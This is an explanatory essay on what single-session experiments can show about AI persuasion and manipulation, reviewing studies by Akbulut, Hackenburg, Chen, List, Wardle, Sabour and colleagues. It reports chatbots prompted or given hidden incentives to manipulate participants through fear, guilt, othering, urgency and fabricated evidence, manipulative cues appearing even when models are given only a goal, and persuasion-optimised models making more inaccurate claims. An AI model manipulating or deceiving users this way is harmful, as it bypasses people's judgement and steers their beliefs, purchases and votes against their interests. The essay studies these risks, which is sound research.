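# What short studies of AI manipulation can and cannot show about deployed and future systems

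## What a one-session study measures and what it leaves out

Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can argue for a position, answer objections and adjust their tone to the user. People ask them about health, money and politics. Researchers, regulators and developers worry that chatbots could change what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it.

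Most measurements of manipulation risk come from experiments in which a paid volunteer talks to a chatbot once, for about ten minutes, and then rates an opinion. The people we worry about choose to start talking, come back for months, and often use a system that stores what they told it before. How well the experimental results apply to them is a question of external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, treatments, outcomes, settings and times.

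Here, persuasion means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, rather than giving them reasons they can inspect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They say rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents the facts so that the listener never examines the evidence properly. They count deception as a kind of manipulation, but not coercion, which takes options away, or nudging, which rearranges them.

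They also separate two harms. Every manipulation attempt does some process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. A rating scale measures neither directly. If someone moves from 40 to 65 after a chat, the number doesn't show whether good evidence or an appeal to guilt moved them. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy", even though they set out to study manipulation.

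### The usual experiment

Their study follows the standard design on an unusually large scale, with 10,101 participants in nine experiments. They recruited people in the UK, the US and India through crowd-working platforms, which are websites where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant first recorded a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, the scale measured how much they supported a public policy, how they would split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

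The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to a set of flip cards with printed arguments and the rest to a chat with Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model. The chat ran for at least five exchanges, and the model had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards participants gave their rating again and decided whether to take some small action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The session ended with a questionnaire and a debriefing, which included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The debriefing had to correct a lot of false information, because the researchers had made up the funds, the supplements and the charities behind the petitions.

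The random draw is what makes the result causal. Each participant has two possible final ratings, Y(1) after the AI conversation and Y(0) after the control, and nobody can observe both in the same person. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the gap between their means estimates the average treatment effect:

ATE = average over participants of [ Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) ]

If the chat group ends at 62 and the control group at 55, the estimate is 7 percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. The estimate would be unbiased even without the opening rating, which researchers collect to reduce noise and to see who started out opposed.

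An average treatment effect depends on what the control group did, which varies between studies. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for a pro-immigration policy, while their control group watched a video about an unrelated subject. Their effect is therefore the difference between hearing the chatbot's arguments and hearing no arguments on the topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that were slanted towards one side, so their effect is what a conversation adds beyond slanted reading. In the health experiments, participants who talked to a model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate were sometimes less likely to strengthen their belief than participants who read the cards. The researchers suspect that the cards, which were presented as focus-group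 reviews, were very convincing. A persuasive chatbot could therefore show only a small effect in this design.

The two teams also report different quantities. Chen and colleagues give mean differences, while Akbulut and colleagues give odds ratios for whether a person's belief hardened or crossed the midpoint. Comparing the effect of AI persuasion across papers therefore also requires checking which quantity each paper reports.

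### Where a result can fail to carry over

Methodologists commonly sort the threats to external validity into people, treatments, outcomes and settings. The political scientist Druckman, who reviewed research on persuasion in general, organises it under nearly the same headings and calls the literature fragmented, with few generalizable findings. He files time under settings. For AI it deserves a heading of its own, because the product changes within months while its name may stay the same. One example for each:

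- People: workers on a task platform are used to screens, questionnaires and strangers' instructions. A recently bereaved person who talks to a companion app at night may respond quite differently.
- Treatments: the tested chatbot has secret orders to promote one investment fund. An ordinary assistant has no such orders, but it may remember the user's debts.
- Outcomes: the study records a slider position. The outcome that matters is a vote, a purchase or a decision to stop taking a medicine.
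- Settings: Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the invented charities. At home a user can check a claim or ask a friend.
- Times: a result obtained with a 2025 model describes that model, and a public with 2025's experience of chatbots.

A difference under one of these headings biases the result only if it is related to the size of the effect. If everybody responded to a chatbot in the same way, an unrepresentative sample would still give the right answer. Researchers can also correct for differences they have measured, by giving more weight to the kinds of participant their sample has too few of. They cannot do this for a trait they never recorded or a condition that did not vary in the study. For example, if every participant had one conversation, reweighting the data cannot show how people would respond after a hundred.

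If a chatbot influenced people in one setting, we can infer with fairly weak assumptions that it will influence them in the same direction elsewhere. But estimating risk requires knowing the size of the effect, and inferring that the size will be the same elsewhere takes strong assumptions.

The economist List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, cites an analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues of 86 meta-scientific studies, in which effect sizes varied more with design and analysis than with population. Allowing for all three sources of variation roughly doubled the standard errors. The DeepMind study did find differences between populations. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference, while 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US showed none. These figures establish that Indian participants behaved differently in the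 experiment, but they are much weaker evidence that the AI affected them differently. The tests pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred, not how much the AI added over the cards, and the policies under discussion differed from country to country.

### From an average effect to harm in a population

Suppose the question is how much harm a manipulative chatbot would do across a whole population. A simple piece of accounting shows what an answer would need:

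H = Σᵢ pᵢ × eᵢ(dᵢ) × hᵢ

The sum runs over every person i. pᵢ is the chance that the person is exposed at all, dᵢ is their dose of exposure, measured in sessions or minutes, and eᵢ(dᵢ) is the change in their belief or behaviour that this dose produces. The last factor, hᵢ, is the harm per unit of change. It can be negative, as when a chatbot talks someone out of a false belief about vaccines.

A one-session study estimates the average of eᵢ(1), which is the mean effect on people who volunteered, at a dose of one. The fee and the instructions make exposure nearly certain, so the result can't be used to estimate p. The study also provides little information about h, for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm in an experiment on people, so they used small, pretended stakes in theirs.

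The same study result can go with very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people use the system, how often they return, and how they act on what they hear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study finds a mean effect of 5 points, that a town has 1,000 adults, and that each point an ordinary user moves counts as one unit of harm. If every adult had the conversation, the harm would be 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 units. If each adult had only a 5% chance of ever starting it, the expected number of users would be 50 and the expected harm would be 50 × 5 = 250 units. But if ten of those 50 came back every day, moved by 30 points, and acted on what they heard in ways that made each point twenty times as harmful, the total would be 40 × 5 + 10 × 30 × 20 = 6,200 units.

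Measuring the average of each factor separately would not be enough either. Among the fifty users in the last case, the mean effect is 10 points and the mean harm per point is 4.8 units. Multiplying these averages by the number of users gives 2,400 units, well under half of the true total, because the users with the largest effects also suffer the most harm per point.

The error can therefore go in either direction, since forced attention raises the estimate. Chen and colleagues use the political scientist Zaller's idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and they criticize nearly all research on AI and political persuasion for measuring only acceptance. Campaigns spend a great deal of money to get people to look. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot did about as well as campaign advertisements once participants were exposed to either, so the practical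 comparison depended on how cheaply each could reach an audience. A lab study that pays people to take part leaves out the difficulty of getting their attention.

A single short session probably understates the influence a chatbot could have over longer use. Participants in Chen and colleagues' first experiment typed a median of about 98 words in four turns, far less contact than a daily user has with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues argue that tests built on a single written message may understate what a chatbot can do, since earlier research often finds extended conversation especially persuasive. But a one-session study can't show how the effect changes over fifty sessions. The effect may not grow in proportion to the number of sessions, and it could even shrink if people tire of a system or learn its habits.

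In a one-session study, the participant and the chatbot have no shared history, so the model has no earlier conversations to draw on and the participant has no attachment to protect. The people most at risk may also be missing from the sample. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable populations, mental health, companionship and romance among the things they did not test. These omissions would tend to make a short study understate the danger.

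The formula also has gaps. It counts only outcome harm, so a failed manipulation attempt adds nothing to the total. It treats harm as proportional to the change. And it adds up harm to each person separately, which leaves out the effects of a user passing a new belief on to friends, or of one system influencing millions of people in the same direction.

### The argument over laboratory experiments

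None of this is peculiar to AI. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about what a laboratory result is worth, and List's working paper is a recent defence of the laboratory by someone better known for experiments outside it. He compares the laboratory with the natural field experiment, in which people go about their ordinary business without knowing that a study is under way. He writes the gap between the two estimates as a sum of four parts:

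lab effect − field effect = Δ(population) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

A study's results can differ from behavior outside it because the study draws people from the wrong pool, puts them in an artificial situation, lets them know that someone is watching, or includes only those who agreed to come. Participants who know they are being watched may show demand effects, giving the answer they think the researcher wants. The difference can be large. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, 60 to 80 percent of laboratory subjects give something away. List cites a version in which people had earned the money and were completely anonymous, and over 95 percent of them gave nothing.

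List classes a stylised online task on Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, as a laboratory experiment with a different convenience sample. Matching the sample to the census helps less than it seems to. List points out that a 35-year-old graduate who agrees to take a paid study differs in some way from someone with the same demographics who declines.

List argues for keeping laboratory experiments because they give researchers control. A causal estimate requires that people receive the treatment they were assigned, that they don't affect one another, and that the researcher sees everyone's outcome. An experimenter can enforce all of this in a laboratory. Outside it, a person assigned to go without a chatbot can open a rival one, and the users who were worst affected may be missing from the data. *12 Best Practices for Leveraging Generative AI in Experimental Research*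 (Chang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), which List co-wrote, treats measuring a causal effect as the first step and predicting whether it transfers to another place, time or scale as a further problem. Researchers can study transfer experimentally too, by running designs that differ in one respect and measuring the difference between their results.

Results from field experiments don't automatically apply to other places and times either. In List's example, an experiment on a retailer's customers in Atlanta in 2026 gives the effect for those customers in that year, and estimating the effect in Phoenix in 2030 takes further work. The same is true when a chatbot company tests two versions of its product on live users.

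Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, think the problem starts with how researchers define persuasion. They argue that most studies treat it as a short-term change of attitude, measured before and after exposure to a stimulus. They would also count changes in behaviour, lasting changes in belief, and changes in where people get information. Their argument draws partly on rereading transcripts from an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The participants most invested in a theory often resisted, some by treating the chatbot as a naive person, including one who told it that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows".

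Random assignment averages over whatever participants think of the chatbot, so their views do not undermine the average effect in such a trial. But if those views govern how far the chatbot influences people, the effect outside the trial will shift as the views shift, and months of use are likely to shift them. Wardle and colleagues also object that no two participants get the same treatment, since the model generates each conversation anew. List's conditions for a causal estimate include a single, well-defined version of the treatment. A researcher can meet that condition by defining the treatment as assignment to a particular model with a particular prompt, and averaging over the resulting conversations. The estimate then applies only to that model and prompt.

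Wardle and colleagues disagree with List less than their papers' titles suggest. They grant that randomised trials remain essential but call them insufficient, and List would not dispute that trials are insufficient. His programme looks more useful where researchers can randomly assign the missing factor, such as the number of sessions or whether the system remembers the user. It is harder to apply to manipulation. List defends experiments on unaware people on the ground that they carry no more than minimal risk and leave subjects no worse off than ordinary life would, and a researcher who secretly set a manipulative chatbot on its users could hardly claim that. Such experiments are the only design that closes all four of List's gaps, but they are also the design researchers can least often use to study the most serious cases.

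## Single-session experiments and the attention they pay for

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), is probably the largest single-session project on AI persuasion. It covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. As is usual in these studies, participants rated their views on a political issue, chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their views again. The experiments used 707 issues and 19 models. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

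The average version of the chatbot moved people's views by 9.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message, and its successor, GPT-4.5, was 52% more persuasive.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The researchers mainly wanted to know what increases the effect. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model came with a modest gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same underlying scale but different post-training differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. On the researchers' trend line, a model would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain as much.

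The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching a model to copy successful dialogues barely helped. They got better results by adding a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which already had heavy post-training, gained only about 0.6 points on average.

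The effect also depended on which of eight prompts the researchers gave the chatbots. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners favour did worse than this basic prompt: appealing to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model information about the participant never added more than a point.

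Persuasion tended to rise with the number of checkable claims the chatbot made, by about 0.3 points per claim, but accuracy often fell. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims. In one arm, the researchers told a model to make information up, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive.

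This is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. The chatbot gives reasons the participant could check in principle, but nobody can check 25 claims in a nine-minute chat.

The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These estimates apply to people who sit through the conversation.

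### Chatbots against practised human persuaders

A large persuasive effect from an AI would be less worrying if a skilled human could match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing participants in live text chats with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. Each conversation was about one of ten UK policy positions, and the median length was 14 minutes. The control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. All the persuading models used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the Levers study.

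The human side included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, and the best performer stood to win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
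|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

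The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They came back making 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. (The 4.1-point lead in the last row uses a separate estimate of the AI's effect for each study. On that basis its lead over the same class of debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6.)

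The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from putting far more material in front of the reader in the same quarter of an hour, rather than from greater rhetorical skill.

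That advantage depends on people reading the messages. The AI wrote 294 words a turn for six or seven turns, so each participant, paid about £12 an hour, received around 1,900 words of political argument. Participants could leave after the second turn, and they stayed just as long with the wordy AI as with the slowed one, which suggests that the long messages didn't drive them off. But they had set the time aside, whereas a voter who gets a 300-word text message about planning law while waiting for a bus can easily ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the conditions under which AI did best are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

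Other features of the set-up may have handicapped the humans. Nobody could paste text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so debaters couldn't use prepared answers as a campaign volunteer might. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the result is solid for strangers typing to each other but leaves open how the AI would do against a friend or a family doctor. The AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did in a further study, although its effect on attitudes shrank considerably over the following months.

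### Receiving a message and accepting it

Multiplying Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, gives the effect of a campaign on the people it targets:

change per person targeted = r × a

Here r is the share of targeted people who receive the message, and a is the average change among those who do. In a paid study r is close to 1, so the effect it reports is a. In both projects above, participants had to pass a screening test before the conversation, and no more than about 5% of those assigned to a condition dropped out afterwards.

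Chen and colleagues tried to estimate r. They paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, which makes r about 0.9%. If the conversation moved those 73 people by 5 points, the average change per person targeted would be 0.0088 × 5, or about 0.04 points. That is over a hundred times smaller than the effect per person in the laboratory, even if the chatbot has the same effect on everyone who talks to it.

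The second factor may change as well. People who respond to an advertisement have selected themselves, so their average response may differ from that of a paid sample. Some will be curious and open to persuasion, while others will want to argue. Of the 102 people who wrote anything after seeing the $1 offer, 29 stopped after a single message. After comparing transcripts, Chen and colleagues judged that their paid survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people who came through Meta.

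The finding that a chatbot only matches advertising comes from two survey experiments. The first, with 5,198 participants, compared the chatbot with a three-minute film of a teacher explaining why he supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Both immediately raised support by about 13 points. The second, with 5,267 participants, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. It found no consistent difference between the chatbot and the advertisements, though the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point agreement scale.

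Chen and colleagues' chatbot was doing something different from the one that beat world champions, which may explain why the results look inconsistent. They instructed it to build rapport, listen and show vulnerability, an approach taken from canvassing research and similar to the deep canvassing that performed poorly in the Levers study. In the first experiment, it wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than the AI in the expert study averaged per reply. Chen and colleagues also used older models. Their finding that chatbots only match advertisements may therefore understate what a campaign could achieve with a current model and a better prompt.

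Bloomberg Opinion's *AI Is Getting Dangerously Good at Political Persuasion* gives a much larger ratio from other experiments, in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk to voters about candidates. According to the column, their 2025 paper in *Nature* found chatbots ten times as effective as television advertisements and other traditional media. That ratio depends heavily on where the figure for advertising comes from. If an advertisement keeps only a seventh of its survey effect when it competes for attention at home, a chatbot tested in a survey would appear seven times as persuasive as an advertisement tested in the field, even if the two were equally persuasive in a survey.

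### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps in an estimate of cost. For either method the calculation is:

cost per persuaded voter = price of one exposure ÷ (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)

The researchers used a survey effect of 5 points, roughly what remained of the initial 13 at a later follow-up. For the price of one exposure, they used $0.05, which campaign professionals quoted for an unskippable YouTube advertisement in the 2024 election. They also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would survive, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The resulting cost is $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

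For the chatbot, they priced a conversation in three ways:

- Unpaid advertisements on Meta cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Adding about five cents of computing for each gives $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter.
- Advertisements with the $1 payment brought the price down to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded voter.
- Recruiting on Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, which works out at $48.

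All three figures assume that 100% of the survey effect survives. Chatbots come out cheaper only because Chen and colleagues let them keep the whole effect while cutting the advertisements to a hundredth of theirs. The experts' median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%. Putting those into the same formula changes the comparison:

| Share of its survey effect that an advertisement keeps | Cost per persuaded voter |
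|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 |
| 14% (median) | $7 |
| 60% (highest) | $1.70 |

At the median, advertising is about seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. Even at 1%, the Meta chatbot loses its advantage if it keeps less than about three quarters of its survey effect, and the Prolific chatbot loses its advantage if it keeps less than about half. The chatbot's effect should be discounted less than the video's, because someone typing answers is paying some attention, while someone with a video playing may have left the room. But 100% is generous for the chatbot, because the figure counts anyone who wrote one message.

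Chen and colleagues call their assumption about advertising conservative. It is conservative if the aim is to avoid understating the danger from AI, but it is not a best guess of how the two methods compare. The phrase "persuaded voter" may also mislead, because the experiments measured support for a policy on tuition fees rather than votes.

The number of people who can be reached is a separate limit. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000, if the response rate held up. A month on YouTube could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000 even with the 1% assumption, or 294,000 with the median assumption.

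### Reach and resistance

Across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing this as a reason to expect that quantity could matter more than quality for mass persuasion. In their study, the AI moved people by about 12.9 points and the uncoached debaters by 8.3, so a campaign using the debaters could make up the difference by reaching about 60% more people. The audiences of online posts often differ by much more than that.

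However, AI also changes how many conversations a campaign can hold. A debater paid £30 an hour earns £7 for a 14-minute chat, while the computing for a chat with Chen and colleagues' chatbot costs about five cents. Before chatbots, a campaign that wanted a million personal conversations needed a huge number of volunteers. Now the limit is how many people are willing to have the conversation, and cheaper computing doesn't increase that number.

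In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested whether people object more to political outreach when it comes from a chatbot. They asked 1,800 people in each of the US and the UK to name an issue they cared about and imagine being contacted by a campaign on the other side. Each person read a randomly assigned description in which either a human or a chatbot made contact, either to inform or to persuade. Respondents rated chatbot contact as less acceptable than human contact, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, were keener to avoid future contact, expected less good to come of it and felt a somewhat greater threat to their freedom to hold their own opinion.

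Yet they were no less willing to take part. The difference between human and chatbot on that question was 0.02 points in the US and −0.03 in the UK, both indistinguishable from zero. Using chatbots seems to hurt the campaign's reputation more than it lowers r, and Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out that harm. The harm could be substantial, because everyone who sees an invitation learns that the campaign uses chatbots, including the 99% who never reply, while any gain in support comes only from the few who do.

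Those answers come from Prolific members reacting to a written description. People who do online tasks for money may overstate how readily the public would talk to a campaign's chatbot, and their feelings about an imagined approach are weak evidence of how they would respond to a real one. The response to the Meta advertisements is better evidence on r, but it comes from a small test in which the advertisement carried a university's name.

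### The missing effect outside the laboratory

Sceptics argue that if chatbots can move opinions by ten points in ten minutes, and hundreds of millions of people now use them, somebody should have seen public opinion or an election result move. Since nobody has clearly shown that, they conclude that the effect must mostly disappear outside the laboratory.

How much we can conclude from the lack of observed effects depends on how large an effect we should have expected to see. To have a good (80%) chance of detecting a change of δ in the share of people who support something, an experimenter needs about 4/δ² people in each of two groups, when support is near one half. Detecting a 5-point change among people who all have the conversation takes about 1,600 per group. Detecting the 0.04-point change per person targeted from the Meta example takes around 20 million per group, far more than any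 opinion poll includes. Low take-up of a campaign's chatbot limits the harm it can do, but also makes any harm harder to detect.

We can learn almost nothing about an effect of that size from the absence of evidence. That absence does count against the idea that one actor is already using chatbots to move a large part of an electorate ten points in the same direction, since ordinary polling would detect that. But many smaller effects would go undetected. If chatbots moved some users left and others right, the national average could stay the same while millions of people changed their minds. And when opinion does shift, analysts have no similar country without chatbots for comparison.

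A campaign could measure this better by randomly choosing which voters on its list receive texts from a chatbot, then surveying everyone on the list. It could save much of the money by waiting until people reply before assigning them to a political or a non-political conversation, which brings the required sample back to a few thousand. The share who replied would give r, and the experiment would give a among the people who chose to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Those reports establish that the practice exists but don't show what effect it has.

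The strongest reply to the sceptics is that much of the exposure doesn't have to be bought. People already choose to ask general-purpose chatbots about politics, and social media users ask them to settle public arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite studies in which exchanges like these shifted people's political views. Once someone has opened a chatbot app and asked about immigration, r is already 1, and Chen and colleagues' $3.68 per conversation doesn't apply.

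The laboratory value of *a* may not apply here. Researchers assigned the experimental chatbots an issue and instructed them to argue for one side with as much evidence as they could. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and the user picks the topic and can ask for the opposing case. People who start conversations on their own therefore give the attention missing from the campaign scenario, but the assistant usually isn't making the deliberate effort to persuade that produced the large effects.

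The cost of reaching people mainly holds back outsiders who have to attract users to their own chatbot. As Bloomberg Opinion points out, a campaign adviser can't simply alter ChatGPT, which has about 900 million weekly users. Its developer can alter it, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. A company that changed how its assistant discusses a tax proposal would pay nothing for its users' attention. If it made the change for everyone at once, outside researchers would have no unaffected users for comparison.

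## Instructed persuasion and unprompted manipulation

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers told the model to change the participant's mind. These experiments measure what a model can do for someone who wants to misuse it, such as a fraudster or a company with a product to push, because they would also give the model instructions. But most people talk to assistants that nobody has instructed to persuade them. The risk to them depends on how often those assistants manipulate people without being told to.

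Researchers distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it behaves manipulatively, from its efficacy, which is how much that behaviour changes people's beliefs or actions. Propensity depends on the setting as well as the model. A chatbot that rarely manipulates anyone as a homework helper might do so often once a company gives it a sales target. Companies usually set such targets in the system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally can't see. Unprompted manipulation is manipulation that the model wasn't instructed to carry out, so nobody can identify it with confidence without knowing what the system prompt contained.

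### A goal without tactics

The Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people measured both quantities. The control group used one-sided flip cards, and in two other conditions people talked to Gemini 3 Pro. Under "explicit steering", the hidden prompt gave the model a side to argue for and told it to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", the prompt also gave the model a side but listed no tactics, and it told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

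To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model check each reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was explicitly steered and in 8.8% when that model was given only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means turning the listener against another group.

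These are shares of replies, and the share of conversations with a cue is higher. If cues occurred at random in 8.8% of replies, about 37% of conversations with five replies, the minimum length, would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower.

The automated judge also makes mistakes. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. Experts who labelled a few of the hard cases agreed with it slightly more often than chance would predict. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is therefore more trustworthy than either number alone.

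More than tripling the rate of cues made little difference to what people believed afterwards. The table gives the share of participants whose belief changed, calculated from the study's published counts. A belief "strengthened" if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured. It "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards argued for.

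| Domain and outcome | Flip cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The study also measured two behavioural outcomes in each domain, bringing the total to twelve comparisons between the AI conditions. Nine showed no significant difference. The exceptions were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health.

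Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful. The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because they counted cues only in the public policy experiments, where they had validated the judge. In finance and health, where telling the model to manipulate sometimes changed the outcome, we don't know how many cues participants saw. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the conditions were equal. For strengthened policy beliefs, the conditions differed by about 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 6.

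The results for individual cues were mixed. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those whose conversations contained othering or attempts to make them distrust the people and institutions around them were more likely to. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. But the researchers didn't randomly assign cues, so these correlations can't show which tactics work. A model might well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it had helped.

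The differences between domains depend heavily on the cards. Compared with the cards, explicit steering multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, so the researchers describe the AI as highly effective in finance and least effective in health. But 59% of people who talked to the explicitly steered model about health strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance. The finance ratio is so large mainly because the finance cards persuaded hardly anyone. The model may also have performed worse on health, where its safety training could have made it stick closely to its script. Participants in the goal-only condition rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health and 4.3 on policy.

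Results also differed by country. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than participants from the other countries to take the actions on offer, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen a policy belief and to donate.

Neither AI condition shows what Gemini does by default, because both gave it a side to argue for. The study's closest evidence comes from simulated policy conversations in which another language model played the participant. When the prompt only asked the tested model to help the participant decide, cues appeared in 1.9% of replies. Giving it a persuasive goal raised the rate to 22.3%, and adding tactics raised it to 64.5%. The rates in both persuasive conditions were more than twice those with real people, so 1.9% is a poor estimate of the rate real users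 encounter. Still, the goal alone raised the rate almost twelvefold, which suggests that most of the manipulation in the goal-only condition came from having a side to argue.

### Hidden incentives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 233 participants each discussed three hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. The decisions were about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, and each had one good option and three harmful ones. In one case, the user wanted a fitness tracker for at most $150, and the manipulative assistants had to promote an unreviewed one sold by pre-order on the seller's own website.

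All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative one had a scoring rule that awarded 100 points if the participant came to prefer the hidden target, 50 points for another harmful option and none for the good option. A third had the same rule plus a list of eleven tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery, urgency and fabricated evidence.

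| Share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden incentive did great harm, and adding the list of tactics had no measurable further effect. As in the DeepMind study, giving the model an objective seems to be enough, so a bad actor would need no expertise in psychology. However, the trial was too small to show that the tactics were useless. With about 38 people per group in the purchase decisions, the data are compatible with the tactics making outcomes better or worse by more than ten points.

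The assistant without the list was still instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs and emotions, consider the weaknesses that go with their personality, and then choose a strategy. The researchers supplied the personality scores. The study therefore compares a model given a list of tactics with one that had to come up with its own. Participants may have found the listed tactics easier to spot. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of those who faced the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the assistant with only the incentive and none for the neutral assistant. The difference between the two manipulative assistants could be due to chance.

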